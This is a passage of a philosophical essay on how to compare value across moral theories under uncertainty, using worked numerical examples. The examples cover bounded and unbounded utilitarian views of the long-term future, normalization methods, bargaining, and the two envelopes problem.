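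It also avoids most swamping, because nobody has to want something a billion times more just because a theory assigns it a billion times the value. But the result depends on how much a person cares about morality. Makins accepts this because he is describing what is rational given a person's aims, and a rational choice can still be morally wrong. This dependence means his numbers can't measure how much value a future loses. For example, someone who cared little about future people would record only a small loss if those people never existed.

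### Deciding without comparisons

*The Hard Problem of Intertheoretic Comparisons* describes the philosopher Jennifer Carr's proposal to do without theories and instead use a person's credences about an option's true degree of choice-worthiness. Someone might have 50% credence that it is 10 and 50% that it is 2, for an expected value of 6, without assigning either number to a theory. Ron Aboodi replied in 2022 that this approach faces the same difficulty, because the person still has to justify placing the two possibilities on one scale. Aboodi seems right about the four futures. Someone who is unsure whether B is better or worse than A needs to know how much better or worse it might be, and the usual reasons for an answer come from the total and average views.

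In 2014, Johan Gustafsson and Olle Torpman defended a simpler policy, My Favourite Theory, under which a person acts on the theory in which they have most credence. Someone with 51% credence in total utilitarianism would choose A, however bad A is on the average view. The policy doesn't require comparing units, so anyone who wants to show that it ignores higher stakes must first compare stakes across theories.

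*Second Thoughts About My Favourite Theory* (Gustafsson 2022) gives an objection that does not rely on such comparisons. Suppose someone has equal credence in two theories and will soon read an argument that raises their credence in one of them to 60%. They will then choose between a risky option, worth 5 on the theory the argument favours and 1 on the other, and a safe option, worth 4 on both. My Favourite Theory requires the risky option whichever theory the argument favours. But whichever theory is true, there is only a 60% chance that the argument will favour it. On each theory, the plan to take the risky option therefore has an expected value of 0.6 × 5 + 0.4 × 1 = 3.4, while the safe plan is worth 4. The person knows in advance that following My Favourite Theory is worse in expectation, whichever theory is true.

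Gustafsson argues that the problem extends to other approaches that avoid comparing theories, including variance normalization. Narrow variance normalization fails in this case because, with two options, it always recommends the one preferred by the theory with the larger credence. A broad version, normalized over all the outcomes in the example, would give the theories equal units and recommend the safe plan. It passes this test only because its exchange rate between the theories stays the same from one choice to the next.

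Other proposals replace the calculation with a negotiation. Nick Bostrom suggested imagining a parliament in which each theory has delegates in proportion to a person's credence in it, and the delegates bargain over what to do. Hilary Greaves and Owen Cotton-Barratt have studied a more formal version based on the mathematician John Nash's work. When the theories have equal credence, it multiplies together each theory's gain over what would happen if negotiations failed, and selects the option with the largest product. Changing a theory's unit multiplies every option's product by the same amount, so it can't change which option is selected.

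Bargaining removes the need for a common unit, but it requires another zero point, the outcome if negotiations fail, and the result depends on that outcome. Suppose failure would lead to future D, and ignore lotteries between futures. B gains 56 on the total view and nothing on the average view, for a product of 0. C gains 14 on the total view and 2 on the average view, for a product of 28. A is worse than D on the average view, so C wins. If failure instead leaves each theory with its worst score, 49 on the total view and 1 on the average view, the products are 0 for A, 336 for B and 112 for C, so B wins.

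### Sceptics

Some philosophers deny that comparing value across moral theories makes sense. Riedener quotes Edward Gracely, who called such comparisons "essentially meaningless", and James Hudson, who thought that rival theories generally have no common measure. John Broome holds that, for most theories, the units of value differ and can't be sensibly averaged. The strongest argument for scepticism is that a theory's ranking of prospects leaves its unit of value arbitrary, and its value function may represent nothing beyond that ranking.

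There is an obvious way to compare the theories about humans and animals, which is a good reason to doubt that moral theories can never be compared. Tarsney adds that within a single theory, too, some considerations can't be compared. Someone might think that duties to country and family are incomparable, but that is no reason for an investor to stop calculating expected returns. Even if some theories can't be compared, a person can still weigh the ones that can.

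Neither reply provides an exchange rate between total and average utilitarianism. Someone who doubts that the two theories can be compared can still score a future separately on each. Measured from zero wellbeing, B reaches 60% of the best available total and 78% of the best available average. But the sceptic will not average the two percentages, because that would treat the distance from zero to the best as equal on both theories.

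## How the choice of scale reverses a decision between two futures

Moorhouse and MacAskill average percentages of this kind in *No Easy Eutopia* to show how much the result depends on that assumption. They imagine someone who divides their credence equally among three utilitarian views. On the first, value has no upper or lower limit. On the second, it has both. On the third, it has the same upper limit as on the second but no lower limit. The table sets extinction at 0 and the best feasible future at 1 on each view.

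| View | Best feasible future | Common-sense utopia | Extinction | Worst feasible future |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unbounded | 1 | 0.0001 | 0 | −1 |
| Bounded above and below | 1 | 0.8 | 0 | −1 |
| Bounded above only | 1 | 0.8 | 0 | −10,000 |

Common-sense utopia is barely better than extinction on the unbounded view because it uses so little of the universe. It is close to the best future on the other two views because, on those views, extra happy people soon add very little value. The figure of −10,000 is a mild illustration. *Beyond Existential Risk* argues that with about 10²² star systems within reach, a universe devoted to suffering could be more than 10²² times as far below zero as the upper limit is above it.

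The obvious way to combine the views is to average each column. Common-sense utopia then scores 0.533, so a guarantee of it is as good as a 53.3% chance of the best future with extinction otherwise. A 60% chance would be better than guaranteed common-sense utopia, although it is worse on two of the three views, because it is better by 0.6 on the unbounded view and worse by only 0.2 on each of the others.

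Forethought calls this way of averaging "entirely arbitrary". The best future scores 1 in every row only because Moorhouse and MacAskill chose that scale, and a different unit for the unbounded view would change the averages.

### One pair of options on three scales

The essay then compares two options. The safety-focused one will probably lead to common-sense utopia. The upside-focused one will probably lead to the best future but might lead to the worst.

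| | Best future | Common-sense utopia | Extinction | Worst future |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety-focused | 5% | 90% | 5% | 0% |
| Upside-focused | 70% | 0% | 20% | 10% |

On the unbounded view, the safety-focused option is worth about 0.05 and the upside-focused option 0.7 − 0.1 = 0.6. With limits in both directions, they are worth 0.77 and 0.6. With only an upper limit, they are worth 0.77 and 0.7 − 1,000 = −999.3. The upside-focused option is therefore better only on the unbounded view.

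To combine these figures, we have to pick a difference in value and treat it as the same size on all three views. In the next table, we divide each view's figures by the chosen difference and then average them. Extinction has a value of zero in every row, but each row has its own unit, so the options' values can be compared only within a row.

| Difference treated as equal | Safety-focused | Upside-focused | Better option | Common-sense utopia as a share of the best |
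|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extinction to best | 0.53 | −333 | Safety | 53% |
| Worst to best | 0.14 | 0.17 | Upside | 40% |
| Worst to extinction | 0.27 | 0.37 | Upside | 40% |

The person's credences, the probabilities and each view's ranking of the options are the same throughout. The better option changes because the unit does.

In the first row, one outcome on one view determines which option wins. A 10% chance of a future worth −10,000, on a view with a third of the credence, contributes −333. For the upside-focused option to win on this scale, the chance of the worst future would have to fall below about one in 20,000, with the probability removed going to extinction. Alternatively, the person's credence in the third view would have to fall below about 0.02%, with the rest divided equally between the other two.

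The other two scales shrink the third view's figures by a factor of about 10,000. The 10% chance of the worst future then counts as a loss of about 0.1, while the difference between extinction and the best future almost disappears. In the last row, the upside-focused option is better by 0.55 on the unbounded view and worse by 0.17 and 0.10 on the bounded ones, so it comes out ahead overall.

### Variance and pairwise comparisons

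Forethought finds variance normalization more plausible than any of these scales because it doesn't make the stakes generally higher on one view than on another. Forethought reports that, under this rule, the two options are about equally attractive compared with extinction, with the safety-focused one slightly ahead. On the unbounded view, most futures are worth very little compared with the best, so the best one lies many standard deviations above the rest. The step from extinction to the best future is therefore larger on the unbounded view than on either bounded view, which gives the unbounded view more influence over options that aim high.

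The rule requires a prior probability for each outcome, and changing these probabilities can change the verdict. Suppose the best future has a prior probability of 10%, common-sense utopia has 40%, and extinction and the worst future share the remaining 50%.

| Prior chance of the worst future | Safety-focused | Upside-focused |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.469 | 0.673 |
| 0.5% | 0.645 | 0.634 |
| 0.1% | 0.659 | 0.078 |

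The middle row resembles the essay's result, but a moderate change in either direction makes one future clearly better. This happens because making the worst future rarer in the prior lowers the third view's standard deviation, which gives that view more weight. Oddly, the less likely someone initially thought the worst future was, the more strongly the rule favors avoiding a 10% chance of it.

The essay's other favoured approach is to find a point of agreement between each pair of views. On both the unbounded view and the view with only an upper limit, bad things count without limit, and the two views agree about every choice that involves only bad things. Moorhouse and MacAskill support this link by imagining the upper limit falling until the view becomes strict negative utilitarianism, on which only suffering counts. Ordinary and negative utilitarians plausibly agree about how bad suffering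 is, so the worst future should be equally bad on both views.

The two bounded views have the same upper limit, and any reason for putting the limit there applies equally to both, so the distance from zero to that limit should be the same on both. Together, the two links connect all three views. For the figures in the first table, this means multiplying the unbounded row by 10,000 and leaving the other two unchanged. The safety-focused option is then worth about 167 on average and the upside-focused option about 1,667. Forethought also finds the upside-focused option far more attractive under this approach.

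On this scale, common-sense utopia is worth 1 on the unbounded view and 0.8 on the other two. The three views therefore differ little in how good they take that future to be, but they differ in how much better things could get. This counts in favour of the scale, because it seems a more natural description of the dispute than saying that the views agree about the best future and differ by a factor of 8,000 about common-sense utopia. But common-sense utopia's share of the best future's value is only 0.026% on this scale, compared with 53% on the first.

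Moorhouse and MacAskill don't want to draw strong conclusions from this, but they do conclude that, on the most plausible approaches, the distance from zero to the best future is greatest on the unbounded view. That view should therefore have the most influence when every option is better than extinction, and a person unsure among the three views will be fussy about what counts as a mostly-great future. They also note that some approaches are sensitive to extremes in both directions, while others are far more sensitive to bad extremes than to good ones.

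### Discovering a larger universe

Their main objection to using the best or worst future as an anchor comes from the history of astronomy. Around the 1920s, cosmologists began to realize that the affectable universe is over a billion times larger than people had thought. If the best future always counts as 1, that discovery should have cut the unbounded view's weight to less than a billionth of its previous value for anyone considering the same options as before.

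Suppose people think the best feasible future is ten times the size of common-sense utopia. They can choose common-sense utopia for certain, or a gamble with an even chance of the larger future or extinction. Common-sense utopia scores 0.1 on the unbounded view and 0.8 on a bounded view, while the gamble scores 0.5 on both. If they give the two views equal credence, the gamble scores 0.05 higher on average.

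Astronomers then find that the universe is a billion times larger. The gamble's advantage on the unbounded view falls from 0.4 to 0.0000000004. If the larger future was already close to the upper limit, the scores on the bounded view hardly change. Common-sense utopia is now better by 0.15, even though the discovery concerns galaxies that neither option would use.

Forethought calls this absurd, which seems right. If people who value every extra galaxy equally learn that far more is possible than they thought, that is no reason to give their view less weight in a choice the discovery doesn't affect. Anchoring the scale on the worst future causes the same problem, because a larger universe can also contain more suffering.

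Variance normalization avoids the objection only if the prior stays fixed. If we recalculated the variance after every discovery, finding that the universe is larger would again shrink the unbounded view's influence over small choices. *Beyond Existential Risk* describes another scale that avoids the objection, "standard value", which treats the difference between two specified outcomes as equal on every view. The two outcomes in its example are the actual world and the same world except that the speaker stubbed a toe today. If we use extinction and common-sense utopia instead, the safety-focused option is worth about 168 and the upside-focused one about 1,584, close to the pairwise result.

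In a note, Moorhouse and MacAskill give an argument against letting the unbounded view have the most influence. They consider what arrangement delegates for the rival views would have favoured before anyone knew what the universe was like. Suppose delegates for an unbounded and a bounded view think the universe is equally likely to be small or a billion times larger. Each starts with half the influence over what happens in either case. Controlling the small universe is worth 1 on both views, while controlling the large one is worth a billion on the unbounded view but still only 1 on the bounded view.

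The unbounded view's delegates could offer to give up all their influence over the small universe for one more percentage point of influence over the large one. On their view, this trade loses 0.5 if the universe is small and gains ten million if it is large. On the bounded view, it gains 0.5 if the universe is small and loses 0.01 if it is large, so both sides benefit from the trade. If we later discover we live in the small universe, we should act on the bounded view.

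The trade gives the unbounded view more influence when the universe turns out to be large, whereas the anchor gives it less, so the trade doesn't justify using the best future as an anchor. Whether our universe counts as large also depends on what it is compared with. Twenty billion galaxies is enormous by the standards of 1900 but negligible beside a universe in which people could create infinite value. If such a universe was possible, the unbounded view's delegates might have traded away all their influence over ours. The argument's weak point is that nobody made this trade, so a person who wants to know which future is better, rather than how to divide influence fairly among views, has little reason to honour it.

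### Average fractions and ratios of expectations

A statement such as "in expectation, this future reaches 40% of the best" can refer to two different quantities. Suppose a future is worth 80 out of a possible 100 on one theory and 1 out of a possible 10,000 on another. Extinction is worth zero on both, both theories have the same unit of value, and a person gives them equal credence.

The average fraction is the mean of 80% and 0.01%, or about 40%. The ratio of expectations divides the future's expected value, 40.5, by the expected value of the maximum, 5,050, which gives about 0.8%. The two formulas differ only in their weights:

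**average fraction = sum of (credence × fraction)**

**ratio of expectations = sum of (credence × maximum × fraction) / sum of (credence × maximum)**

The second formula gives more weight to theories with higher maximums, so the second theory gets 99% of the weight in the example. If all the maximums were the same size, they would cancel and the two formulas would give the same answer. Using the average fraction to make decisions therefore amounts to assuming that the stakes are equal under every theory.

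The difference can reverse a choice between two projects. One would raise the future's value on the first theory from 80 to 90, and the other would raise its value on the second theory from 1 to 101. The first project raises the average fraction more, by five percentage points compared with half a point, but the second raises expected value more, by 50 compared with 5. With a shared unit, someone who wants to maximise expected value should therefore choose the second project.

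Without a shared unit, only the average fraction can be calculated. We could divide all of the second theory's values by 1,000 and represent that theory equally well. The future would then be worth 0.001 out of 10, and the ratio of expectations would rise from 0.8% to 73%, while the average fraction would stay at 40%. The average fraction is less objective than this stability makes it look. It correctly represents the percentage someone expects the true theory to give, but it doesn't determine how they should trade a gain on one theory against a loss on another.

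Theories may also disagree about which future is best. Suppose two theories each have a maximum of 100, and the best future on either one is worth nothing on the other. A compromise future is worth 70 on both. With equal credence and a shared unit, its expected value is 70% of the expected maximum. But no future is worth 100 on both theories, so if no other future has a higher expected value than the compromise, no decision could avoid losing the remaining 30%. Forethought's example leaves this problem out by treating the best future as the same outcome on all three views.

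### The same problem with two envelopes

The choice of unit can also reverse a decision. Reducing Suffering's *Two Envelopes Problem for Brain Size and Moral Uncertainty* describes Brian Tomasik's example of someone who isn't sure whether small brains count as much as big ones. Suppose an ant is equally likely to count as much as a human or a millionth as much. If we measure in humans, an ant is worth about 0.5 on average, so a hundred ants outweigh one human. If we measure in ants, a human is worth about 500,000 on average, so one human outweighs a hundred ants.

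The moral two envelopes problem is named after a puzzle in which one envelope holds twice as much money as the other, and a faulty argument seems to show that you should swap whichever one you hold. Dollars provide a common unit that exposes the mistake. Tomasik thinks the moral version has no such solution, because different utility functions can't be compared. *The Moral Two Envelopes Problem and the Moral Weights* agrees that some ways of averaging across theories are wrong, but argues that his objection doesn't undermine the Moral Weights Project, which estimates how much the welfare of different species counts.

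The same reversal occurs with the numbers in this section's first table. Measured in best futures, common-sense utopia is worth 0.533 on average across the views, far more than a 1% chance of the best future with extinction otherwise. Measured in common-sense utopias, the best future is worth 10,000 on the unbounded view and 1.25 on each of the others, an average of about 3,334, so a 1% chance of it is worth about 33 common-sense utopias. The first calculation holds the value of the best future fixed across the views, and the second holds the value of common-sense utopia fixed. There is no arithmetical reason to prefer either, but the pairwise argument is at least a moral reason for a choice close to the second.

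### Ten times better, or all the way

Carl Shulman raised this problem in his objection about fragile value in the forum discussion of MacAskill and finm. He thought that securing the optimum in scenarios where civilisation tends to converge on it was far better than "going from 10^-10 to 10^-9 of the optimum" in scenarios where value is fragile.

MacAskill replied that this depends on why the optimum might be easier to reach. If the reason is that future people will work out what is best and promote it, the optimum is the same in both cases and only people's behaviour differs. Going from 10⁻¹⁰ to 10⁻⁹ gains 9 × 10⁻¹⁰ of the optimum, so reaching the optimum from near zero gains about a billion times as much. MacAskill accepted Shulman's argument for this case.

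But the optimum could also be easier to reach because value has a low upper limit. The two optima then belong to different moral theories, and we can't compare percentages of one with percentages of the other until we know how large each is. Suppose the theories share a unit, and the optimum is worth 1 on the bounded theory and 10¹² on the unbounded one. Moving from 10⁻¹⁰ to 10⁻⁹ of the optimum on the unbounded theory is then worth 900 times as much as going from zero to the optimum on the bounded theory. MacAskill said that treating the distance from 0 to 100% as equal on both theories would be "a big mistake", and that it seems natural only because of the notation.

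His distinction is right, but the two cases can overlap. *Beyond Existential Risk* considers two claims: that people will fail to converge only if there is no objective moral truth, and that much less is at stake if there isn't. Anyone who believes both can't treat convergence as a purely factual question, because doubting it also means doubting how much the optimum is worth. The paper rejects the first claim, because people might fail to discover what is good, or discover it and not care. It finds the second hard to assess.

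### When the fraction is defined

Even with a shared unit, the ratio of expectations can break down. *Beyond Existential Risk* considers views on which the best use of resources is a thousand, a hundred thousand or ten billion times as good as typical uses. It doesn't seem reasonable to be a hundred times more confident in the thousandfold view than in the hundred-thousandfold one. Suppose each hundredfold increase in value makes a view only ten times less credible. If the thousandfold view has 1% credence, it adds 10 to the expected value of the best use, the next view adds 100, the next 1,000, and so on without end. The paper takes this as a sign that variance and standard-value scales give too much weight to views with an extreme upside.

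A single theory can have a similar problem. Wilkinson argues in *The Unexpected Value of the Future* that our evidence plausibly supports probabilities on which the expected total value of humanity's future is undefined. One of his comparisons is the Cauchy distribution, a bell-shaped curve whose tails are so thick that it has no average. If he is right, a view that adds up value and ranks options by expected value implies that no real option is ever better than another.

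The table shows when each quantity exists for a person who is uncertain among theories.

| Situation | Average fraction | Ratio of expectations |
|---|---|---|
| Each theory gives the future a fraction, but they share no unit | Defined | Undefined |
| Each theory gives the future a fraction, and they share a unit | Defined | Defined if the expected values are finite |
| The theories share a unit, but the expected maximum is infinite | Defined | Zero for any future of finite expected value |
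| The theories share a unit, but on one of them nothing is better than extinction | Undefined | Defined if the expected values are finite and another theory allows something better |
| One theory only ranks futures | Undefined | Undefined |

The fourth row matters to anyone who gives some credence to negative utilitarianism. Suppose a person has 90% credence in a theory on which a future is worth 80 out of 100, and 10% in a negative view on which the same future is 200 worse than extinction and nothing is better than extinction. If extinction is worth zero, the best achievable value on the negative view is also zero, so the future's value can't be expressed as a fraction of it, and the average fraction across the two theories is undefined. The ratio of expectations can still be calculated if a unit of value is the same size on both theories. The future's expected value is 0.9 × 80 − 0.1 ×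 200 = 52 and the expected maximum is 0.9 × 100 = 90, so the ratio is 58%.
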